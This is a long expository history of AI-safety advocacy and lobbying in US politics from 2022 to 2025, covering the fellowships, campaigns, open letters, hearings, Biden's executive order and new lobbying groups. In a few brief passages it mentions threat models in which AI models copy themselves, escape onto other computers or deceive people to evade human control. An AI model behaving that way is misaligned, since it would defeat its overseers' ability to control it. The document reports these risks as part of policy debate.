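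The manual gives the example of a drug company scientist who spends a year with the Science Committee while the company keeps paying her. She may do so if she does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company. Horizon's first two congressional fellows were in the Senate, which has its own rules, but the example shows why their position was hard to judge. A drug company's interest in a bill is easy to identify, but a foundation that fears AI catastrophe may want a law on AI testing even though it earns nothing from it.

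### The Politico investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported on the fellowships as part of a series by its lobbying reporter, Brendan Bordelon, on the influence of groups connected with AI safety and effective altruism. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* lists the series. Fortune (2023) summarised the report as showing that an organisation backed by Silicon Valley billionaires, with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

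The charge of secrecy is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy's website names all 15 members of the first group and their hosts. But someone meeting a Senate aide would have had no particular reason to look there, and could not easily have guessed the donor's wider aims from the aide's job title.

Critics also saw a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, as saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to work on laws that would govern it. Some fellows had come straight from large AI companies, and Zwetsloot had worked for OpenAI as a contractor for a few months. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. But that was a donation to what was then a nonprofit, and a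 philanthropic funder paid the fellows' salaries, so Stretton goes too far in calling them the industry's staffers. Zwetsloot answered that people who have worked at these companies are often critical of them because of what they saw there.

The most serious complaint, which some AI experts made to reporters, was that Open Philanthropy's network focused on dangers that might arrive years later and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination by automated systems. A legislator's office has limited time, so a fellow who spends it on hypothetical future models may leave less for people whom an algorithm has wrongly turned down for a job.

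Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start. He said Horizon took no policy positions and let fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. It refused money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes. Horizon also said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs. Zwetsloot's examples of fellows' work, none of them about extinction, were checking AI tools for fairness, studying technology infrastructure in Africa, and helping to run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests and masks.

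He chose those examples himself, though, and a donor can have an effect without giving instructions. Open Philanthropy had decided that the programme would concentrate on AI and biotechnology, the two fields where it most feared catastrophe. Horizon's calls for applicants reached readers of the effective altruism forum, who were more likely than most people to share that fear. Even if Horizon treated every applicant fairly, it could still send Congress a group with unusual views. But the hosts interviewed the fellows and could turn them away, and a senator who cared only about present harms could assign a fellow to work on those. Measuring the programme's influence would require knowing what the fellows wrote and what their offices would have done without them.

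The donors' network was also small enough to look like a single operation. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had come from Open Philanthropy. Matheny led CSET and then RAND, and at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy handled the first CSET grant and recommended the larger of the two 2023 gifts to RAND. People who agree about a neglected problem often end up working together, and none of these links is improper. But an official who heard the same warning from a Georgetown analyst, a RAND researcher and a Senate fellow might have thought that three institutions had reached it independently.

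Horizon could have answered much of this criticism by finding more donors. Zwetsloot said that Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one funder among several, and by late 2023 Horizon's supporters included two family foundations. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show 2024 gifts of $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage accounts for other donors, whom the listing does not name, so the money may well have come from a wider group of people, but outsiders cannot tell. The programme survived the criticism, and a 2026 notice at Rutgers invited applications for fellowships starting in 2027 in executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

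### Carrick Flynn runs for Congress

The community made one open attempt to win a seat in these years, while the first fellows were starting work. Carrick Flynn had helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked at CSET, and written about superintelligence with Nick Bostrom. On 1 February 2022 he announced that he was running for the House of Representatives in Oregon's new 6th district, near where he grew up. He entered the Democratic primary, in which the party's voters choose their candidate.

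Flynn campaigned on preventing pandemics, building a green economy and making Congress work better, not on AI. Effective altruists were excited mainly about pandemic prevention. The Biden administration had published a $65 billion plan for it, but Congress had funded almost none of the plan, and no member seemed to treat it as a top priority. Supporters argued that even a chance below 1% of getting the plan through was worth a great deal, because a bad pandemic kills millions of people and costs trillions of dollars.

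Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's largest donors. His super PAC, Protect Our Future, reportedly spent about $11.3 million on the race, almost four times the cost of the first group of fellows. A local Democratic official remembered seeing three advertisements for Flynn in one hour of television. House Majority PAC, which is close to House Democratic leaders, also backed him.

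On 17 May, Flynn came second of nine candidates with 13,052 votes. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with 26,101. Protect Our Future had spent roughly $870 for each vote Flynn received, not counting spending by his own campaign and House Majority PAC. Salinas also had outside help, including about $1 million from BOLD PAC, which supports Hispanic Democrats.

The advertising made Flynn's name familiar but left voters unsure who he was. He had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, and opponents pointed out that he had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections, though he had lived abroad for much of that time. Rivals and a local news outlet portrayed him as a tool of the cryptocurrency industry, though he seems to have had little interest in the industry. The local official counted fewer than ten contributions to his campaign from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for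 Salinas. About 450 people in other states had given to Flynn, many of whom gave the legal maximum.

### Whether effective altruists should seek office

Daniel Eth, an effective altruist who had donated the maximum to Flynn, came away encouraged. He thought most of Flynn's problems were avoidable, because a candidate who had held local office first would have known the party's local figures, had a record to show voters, and been harder to portray as controlled by someone else. Bankman-Fried had backed more experienced candidates elsewhere that spring, and Eth observed that the cryptocurrency attacks mostly failed against them. He advised anyone who might run for office to build local ties early and vote in every election.

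Eth then guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to their local communities and practised the necessary skills. That seems far too high. Open seats are rare, and many competitors have also spent years in local politics. The comparison with Bankman-Fried's other candidates is also weaker than it looks, because he may have picked people who were already likely to win.

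Eth was more convincing about his own side's reasoning. Late in the race, which Salinas won by two to one, a betting market put her and Flynn at about 50% each. Even odds can mean that nobody knows who is ahead, but some supporters took them as a sign that the vote would be close and that a little extra help might decide it.

Another effective altruist argued that the movement should not try to hold office, even if it could win, because a new member of the House has very little power. In the most recent full Congress, only 14 of 101 new representatives had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Democrats already controlled the House but had not passed their own president's pandemic plan. The most likely obstacle was the Senate, where Flynn would have had no vote. His supporters had multiplied enormous stakes by a small probability without seriously asking where the probability came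 from.

The same critic feared that running candidates would do the movement lasting damage. Only about 3% of effective altruists placed themselves on the political right, so nearly all of those who ran would run as Democrats, and the movement would become a faction of one party. Republicans would have less reason to work with it, and opponents in every race would have a motive to attack it. The critic saw its great advantage as the fact that hardly anyone in politics opposed its aims. The critic preferred to persuade people already in office and to work on their staffs, which was close to what CSET and Horizon were doing.

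The Oregon official, who was on the other side of the race, reached a similar view. She thought Flynn's donors would have done more for pandemic prevention by approaching Salinas, who was likely to win and had shown in the state legislature that she could get things done.

The critic was probably right about what Flynn could have achieved at first. Republicans won the House that November, so he would have arrived as a junior member of the minority. The argument is weaker over a longer period, because members gain seniority, and one committed legislator on the right committee can keep a bill alive for years. The argument also applies less to donors who support politicians with their own local following. The race gave almost no evidence about how voters would respond to a candidate who talked about AI, since journalists and voters seem never to have asked Flynn about it.

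### The collapse of FTX

Eth also concluded from the campaign that a candidate's bad press need not hurt effective altruism, because the attacks on Flynn concerned cryptocurrency, his inexperience and his absence from Oregon, and largely ignored the movement. That was reasonable in May 2022, but it depended on people continuing to see Bankman-Fried's business and philanthropy as separate.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw their money and found that much of it was gone. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Prosecutors said that he had used customers' deposits to pay for political donations, and FTX's new managers asked politicians and political committees to return the money. After the collapse, legislators had to explain why they had welcomed his support, and congressional offices took a risk in meeting people from the same movement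 that they had not taken in spring 2022.

The collapse also took away one of the AI safety community's largest sources of money. The staff of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which had made grants for AI safety, resigned as FTX was failing. Groups that had hoped for its support came to depend more on Open Philanthropy, and this made it easier for reporters to trace the community's work in Washington to a single donor.

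Many effective altruists responded by keeping their distance from elections and from the movement's name. This protected their careers but made the remaining work look more secretive. When journalists examined the fellowships in 2023, they treated the connection with effective altruism as news in itself, and the Washington Examiner put it at the start of its headline. Some of this attention would have come without FTX's collapse, because AI had become a much bigger story. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and members of Congress were soon looking for people who could explain it to them.

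## How extinction risk reached Congress in 2023

ChatGPT reportedly had 100 million users by the end of January 2023, two months after its release. Legislators who had never thought about AI could now try it on their phones. When a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that May, its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, also shows senators of both parties regretting how little Congress had done about social media and saying they did not want to repeat the mistake.

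ChatGPT gave the advocates an audience, but little about it suggested that AI might kill everyone. Its obvious faults were making things up and helping students cheat. Public statements by well-known people, most of them made in the spring of 2023, brought the risk of extinction to Congress's attention.

### The pause letter

In March, about a week after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute posted an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a public pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies would not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that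 companies followed them. Other AI research could continue.

The signatories also wanted laws that would outlast the pause, including ones to create a dedicated regulator, track large stocks of computing power, establish liability for harm, and publicly fund safety research. The letter covered propaganda, lost jobs, and loss of control of civilisation, so people with quite different worries could sign it.

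Musk signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. For AI researchers, the most important name was probably Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter had about 27,000 signatures by mid-May and later more than 31,000.

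No leading company paused because of the pause letter. Altman told the senators in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so his company could have met the letter's main demand without changing its schedule. He still thought a fixed-length pause was the wrong approach, because nobody had said what would happen when the six months ended. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

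Katja Grace, who had argued in December that the community was too quick to dismiss slowing down AI, also signed. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said that a call for a pause that got enough attention would help the next one even if it failed. Her interviewer suggested that advocates have limited credibility and might waste it on a false alarm. Grace thought a warning was more like a bet, and that advocates would gain credibility if it proved right. She thought the odds were good because she expected AI to go on looking frightening for the next few years. She also thought that when time is short and the goal is far from what will happen by default, people should ask for roughly what they want instead of moving towards it in small steps.

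Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought its demands were too modest. He explained why in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, published in TIME on 29 March. He expected that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted countries to track sales of advanced chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

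This plan needed even more political support than the mass movements he had advised against in 2008. He had become less hopeful about technical research but no more hopeful about politics. A reporter raised his prediction at a White House briefing the next day, to some laughter. The article may have made the whole subject easier to dismiss as cranky, and it may also have made a six-month pause look moderate, but there is no good evidence for either effect.

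### Altman asks for a licence

Altman testified on 16 May beside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman replied with his views on jobs.

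Marcus pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear, and said he doubted it was unemployment. Altman then said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", but he did not mention extinction. The senators spent most of the nearly three hours on elections, copyright, privacy, children and jobs. Near the end, Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

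The clearest policy proposals came in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone. He then asked for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed:

- a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away
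- safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers
- audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency

He later said the easiest way to set a licensing threshold was by the amount of computing power used to train a model, although the threshold would have to change as methods improved. He preferred to set it by what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted a licensing agency for the much more powerful systems he expected later, and did not think the models of 2023 called for one.

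Marcus also wanted an agency, with a safety review before any product reached 100 million people, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. This astonished Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who compared AI to nuclear power and thought licensing was the simplest way to control AI. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said he had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that an agency was "absolutely" necessary.

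Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". A senator who backed licensing in May 2023 could point out that the head of the best-known AI company wanted it too, which gave the senator political cover that advocates from a small online community could not have provided.

The pause had much less support. Hawley brought up the letter and asked each witness whether its signatories were right. Even Marcus said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and mainly wanted to limit the release of untested products. Blumenthal said "the world won't wait", and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said nobody was pausing. Grace's bet therefore succeeded in part, since the letter had put the idea of a pause before the Senate within two months but had not persuaded the senators who spoke about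 it.

### Twenty-two words from the Center for AI Safety

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Because it named extinction explicitly, the statement made it much harder to think that Altman's worst fear was unemployment.

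According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of three leading developers: Altman, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him and had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. They were the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Microsoft executives also signed, but no Meta leaders did.

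The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to discuss. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, which said it could be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wrote in the LessWrong post *Statement on AI Extinction* that he hoped to bring extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can propose without seeming absurd. Officials who feared ridicule could now cite the professors and chief executives who had signed the statement.

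The statement probably attracted such a list of signatories because it committed them to so little. It gave no probability or date for extinction and proposed no specific action, so a company head could sign it and still train larger models. The heads of the same three companies had not signed the pause letter, which would have required them to stop work.

The discussion in Congress became more direct. In July, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Amodei testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks.

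### Whom the warnings served

Critics argued that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already doing. The first reference in the pause letter is a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors. They objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and passed over the companies that were exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They thought this also helped the companies, because focusing on powerful machines draws attention away from the people who decide how to build and sell them.

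Hendrycks answered that governments had to deal with both present harms and future risks. He said it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering, but pointed out that pandemics had not been on the public's mind before Covid-19. In October the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter asking for policies against "present harms and emerging threats".

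The senators hardly discussed extinction at the May hearing, which offers little support for the fear that it would crowd out everything else. Altman himself said it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks. Extinction may have crowded out other risks in press coverage. Bender and Gebru's complaint about responsibility is harder to answer by adding topics to an agenda, because it concerns who gets to define the problem. Company chiefs had a large part in defining it in 2023.

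Other critics thought the companies wanted regulation that would protect them from competitors. Marcus warned the senators of regulatory capture, where an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. He said heavy requirements might "keep out the little players" while changing nothing else. Hawley said that agencies usually end up serving the interests they regulate, and he proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus objected that lawsuits could take a decade, and Hawley questioned whether Congress would be any faster. In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to restrict their competitors. Meta had an interest too, because it gave its models away and strict licensing might have made that impossible.

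Altman said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with room left for start-ups and independent researchers. A high threshold does exempt small firms, but a firm that tries to catch up with the leaders will eventually cross it and face costs that the leaders can more easily afford. In June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act, which also gave the critics some support because it showed that the company's enthusiasm for regulation depended on the rules.

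A warning that benefits a company can still be true, and self-interest does not explain everyone's position. IBM, a much older incumbent, opposed a new agency. Hinton and Bengio had no AI company to protect, and advocates had worried about extinction for two decades before there was a market to defend.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley announced an outline for an AI law. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, combines ideas from both sides of the May hearing. An independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models, as Altman and Graham had wanted. People harmed by AI could sue, as Hawley had wanted, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would make it harder for companies to capture the new body. The senators also called for export controls, labels on deepfakes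 and strict limits on generative AI involving children.

The licence that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed would have applied to more systems than the one Sam Altman had suggested. Their outline gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that needed a licence, although Altman had said that licensing was meant for later systems. It also included models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The outline does not mention extinction or loss of control, but the licence would have required testing before release, one of the safety community's main aims.

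The idea had expert support as well. The executive director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy had paid to launch, told a House committee in June that the country might need an organisation "to license AI software".

Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. He opened a hearing on the framework on 12 September by saying, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," but Congress has never passed the framework.

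### Schumer's closed forums

The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted to educate senators before they wrote bills. He and three other senators, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates came to the first, on 13 September, along with union and civil-rights leaders. Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone in the room raised a hand.

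That agreement was easy to reach because Schumer did not ask what the government's role should be. He also closed the forum to the press and public, and senators could not question the guests aloud. Hawley refused to attend and asked why the Senate would take private advice from the country's biggest monopolists. Closed meetings can help senators admit what they do not know, but in this one no company chief had to defend a specific rule in public the way Altman had in May.

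The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". Bengio and Russell took part, as did Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who thought such fears far-fetched, and Malo Bourgon, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. The institute had once seen little use in politics, but it was now advising the Senate at the majority leader's invitation.

The forums did not produce a bill. The four organisers eventually published their own framework, which left most of the drafting to committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*.

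### Biden's executive order

The White House moved faster than Congress. In July it obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to test their models for dangers before release. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI.

Most of this order instructs federal agencies on matters such as discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and fraud. Section 4.2 mattered most to the AI safety community because it required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Because a president needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

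Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At its theoretical top speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of that threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

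The order does not mention extinction, but its examples of dangerous models include those that could escape human control by deceiving people. The others are models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks. People had been discussing loss of control on mailing lists about two decades before the order.

| | Altman's proposal, May | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September | Biden's order, October |
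|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a capability threshold, or a computing threshold if that is easier | Advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models in high-risk uses | Those above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data |
| What must developers do? | Obtain a licence, pass safety tests, accept independent audits | Obtain a licence, manage risks, test before release, report incidents | Report plans, security measures and test results |
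| Could the government block a model? | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing the licence | Yes, by refusing the licence | No |
| Status at the end of 2023 | No law | No bill | In force |

Of the three, only the executive order took effect, and it was the weakest. A company that reported alarming test results could still release the model. Presidents can also revoke executive orders, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025.

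### What became of the case against politics

The prediction that nobody would listen held up poorly. After famous scientists and company chiefs had made the fear of extinction respectable, senators of both parties took advice from people who held it, though hardly any of them had voters demanding it. Steven Byrnes's forecast that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies also looked too pessimistic, since the field's two most cited scientists had joined the advocates, although LeCun's reaction partly supported it.

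Grace took the response to the pause letter as some support for her view that the community had misjudged the public, though she admitted it was hard to tell from inside her own bubble. Karnofsky's preference for training experts early also looks better after 2023. When officials suddenly wanted to act, they needed people who could write a computing threshold, such as the RAND staff who reportedly helped with the order.

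Other objections still stood at the end of the year. Durbin had warned in May that Congress was "not designed" for rapid technological change and that the Senate existed to slow things down. By December the advocates had received hearings, forums and an outline, but no statute. Because Congress had not regulated, there had been no test of Karnofsky's fear of premature and harmful regulation, or of Alexander's worry that rules would slow the careful companies and let others overtake them.

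Famous signatories made extinction risk a respectable concern, but they did not give legislators a reason to put AI ahead of other work, because a senator who let the framework lapse still risked few votes. The company chiefs had endorsed regulation in general terms, but Congress had not yet asked them to accept a bill with binding duties.

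## New lobbying groups and industry's counter-lobbying, 2023 to 2025

In spring 2023, senators were asking what kind of AI law to pass, but the AI safety community had no draft bill to offer and no lobbyists to promote one. Jason Green-Lowe, who later ran the Center for AI Policy, believes the community wasted its chance for that reason. Over the following year, people in and around the community built up several groups to do better next time. Most were 501(c)(4)s, so they could lobby without limit. The groups disagreed about how much to ask for and how openly to talk about catastrophe.

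### The new groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) built the biggest team and made fairly modest requests. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up, among the group's donors. ARI takes no money from for-profit companies or abroad.

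In Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI*, Carson worries both about harms such as dangers to children and about losing control of AI that pursues unintended goals. He increasingly thinks these worries belong together, because institutions that AI has already weakened will be worse at dealing with a system out of control. ARI therefore works on almost every part of AI policy. It has backed bills with a fair chance of passing, such as legislation to increase funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards for AI.

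Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reported spending $230,000 on lobbying between July and September 2024. Both of its in-house lobbyists had worked in the Senate, one as chief of staff to Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the other as chief economist of the homeland security committee. The second had also worked in the White House budget office. Legis1, a company that tracks lobbying records, puts ARI's total at $2.81 million between April 2024 and early 2026.

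Encode is older and began with different concerns. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, because she feared that courts and other institutions would trust biased software too much. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, that friends had tried, with little effect, to persuade her that much more powerful AI was coming. She changed her mind after ChatGPT came out in her first year at college and she began using language models every day.

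At first Encode relied on school and college volunteers, who could flood an office with calls. Revanur found it hard to turn those calls into laws, and she didn't want to claim to speak for a public whose views on AI were varied and often vague. Encode then hired professionals and began bringing together groups that already had strong opinions, such as parents' organisations, labour unions and actors. It received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Encode's federal lobbying budget was small. Sunny Gandhi of Encode reported $50,000 for the second quarter of 2025, presumably on the group's behalf, in a filing held by the U.S. Senate (2025).

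The Center for AI Safety, the charity behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, set up a separate Action Fund for lobbying that year after policymakers, including California state senator Scott Wiener, kept asking for help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the new group, and Open Philanthropy had given the parent charity nearly $10 million. In Washington, the Action Fund has concentrated on national security, seeking a way to verify where advanced chips end up after export and more staff for the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

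ControlAI, a campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded in Britain, mainly fears superintelligence, but it began its American lobbying on a very different subject. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* lists two hired lobbyists, both former aides to Republicans in Congress, and three House bills, all about deepfakes or the use of AI to copy people's voices and faces. Congress was already willing to discuss those subjects, so ControlAI may have used them to get meetings.

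### The Center for AI Policy and its model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was the most direct of the new groups, telling congressional offices that AI could cause a catastrophe and that they should pass binding rules to prevent one. Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher, launched it in June 2023 with three other volunteers. None of the four had worked in politics, and most left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter. Green-Lowe, a product-safety lawyer hired to draft legislation, ended up running it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CAIP several grants, and in 2024 other donors gave six-figure sums after half-hour Zoom calls.

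CAIP published its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024 and revised it a year later. The bill covers only the most advanced general-purpose systems and the chips and data centres behind them. In the revised version, a developer would have to pay a private auditor to examine a new model. A small federal office would then check whether the audit was accurate and complete, and could block the model's release if it wasn't satisfied. The office would have special powers to hire technical specialists quickly and pay them more than most officials earn.

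Some companies already let outsiders test their models, but they can limit what the testers see, and often provide only a preliminary version. Green-Lowe thought a legal requirement would give auditors the bargaining power to ask for full access and report what they found. The bill also included:

- **Liability.** If a developer, a maker of add-on software and a user all contributed to a catastrophe, each could owe the full damages, so a developer could not shift the blame to a partner with no money. The government could sue, and so could groups of victims with at least $1 billion in tangible losses.
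- **Hardware monitoring.** The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and verify who their customers were. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.
- **Emergency powers.** The government could act at once against a system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

CAIP did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe wrote that when its staff mentioned one, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but when they talked about mandatory audits, they were invited back. He did want the government to be able to order a pause later. In 2025 the government had no list of the country's data centres and would have needed months to hire people who could make one.

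Nobody in Congress had written anything as complete. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework was one page long. Four other senators, including Republican Mitt Romney, published a two-page outline in April 2024 and turned it into a bill that December, but it covered only the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

In less than two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe said it saw most of the staff responsible for AI about once a quarter. But 406 meetings is only about 50 a quarter in a Congress of 535 members, so CAIP could have met only a small share of offices that often. Its lobbyists had worked for both parties. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* also lists outside lobbyists, including a former chief of staff to two House Republicans.

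Many congressional aides had never heard that AI could be catastrophic. Aides often asked what other groups thought of a proposal, because few members want to back a bill that will fail. To be able to answer, CAIP spent much of its time talking to record companies, open-source developers and academics. The offices of three senior members accepted its edits to their draft bills, such as strengthening the powers of a safety office, but none of the bills passed. CAIP was also the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to work out how laboratories selling synthetic DNA should check their customers.

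### Industry answers the call for licences

The chief executives who asked Congress for regulation in 2023 did not speak for the whole industry. By early 2024, Politico reported, IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated campaign against strict rules that also included Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that America would lose its lead to China under strict safety rules.

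Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also had commercial reasons to oppose strict licensing. It threatened Meta's practice of giving its models away, and Andreessen Horowitz owned stakes in young companies that would have faced the same rules if they caught up with the leading developers.

Some legislators changed their tone. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called himself "freaked out" by frontier AI in 2023. A year later he co-chaired the House task force on AI and said he needed to know exactly what harm a law was meant to stop. His co-chair, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, said in April 2024 that licensing frontier AI was "the wrong path". He accepted that AI could have serious negative effects, but did not count "an army of evil robots" among them. He thought his colleagues had become more realistic.

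Obernolte's comments came after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, but it is hard to say how much those conversations influenced him. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and did not need a lobbyist to explain it to him. Another year had also passed without a disaster. Advocates should have been able to answer Lieu's question, and some members of the effective altruism forum admitted that their side had been too vague about how AI would cause harm.

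The roadmap from Schumer's closed forums, published in May 2024, called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research. The House task force issued its own report that December. Green-Lowe found no proposal in either document for a law that would do much about existential risk, only a general statement that terrorists and hostile states should not get help from AI in making weapons. He wrote that the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes that dismissed the danger as unproven. He was a disappointed lobbyist, but the senators had in fact chosen to spend money first and regulate later, if at all. A year earlier, the Senate had been discussing licences.

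### SB 1047 and the Democrats who opposed it

California's SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first detailed bill with binding duties on which the company heads had to take a position. The final version covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or similar harm.

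The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and Encode were among the bill's co-sponsors. In California, co-sponsoring groups help draft a bill and sit in on the negotiations, so people from the AI safety community worked on legislative text in a way they rarely could in Washington. They also recruited unions and Hollywood actors to support the bill, and Elon Musk endorsed it.

Dean Ball, who would later co-write Trump's AI Action Plan, thought this closeness was the problem. He argued that groups funded by effective altruists had shaped early AI policy because they were the only people who turned up. He wrote that Schumer's forums had exposed senators in Washington to other experts, but that nothing similar had happened in Sacramento. Hundreds of academics opposed the bill, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun.

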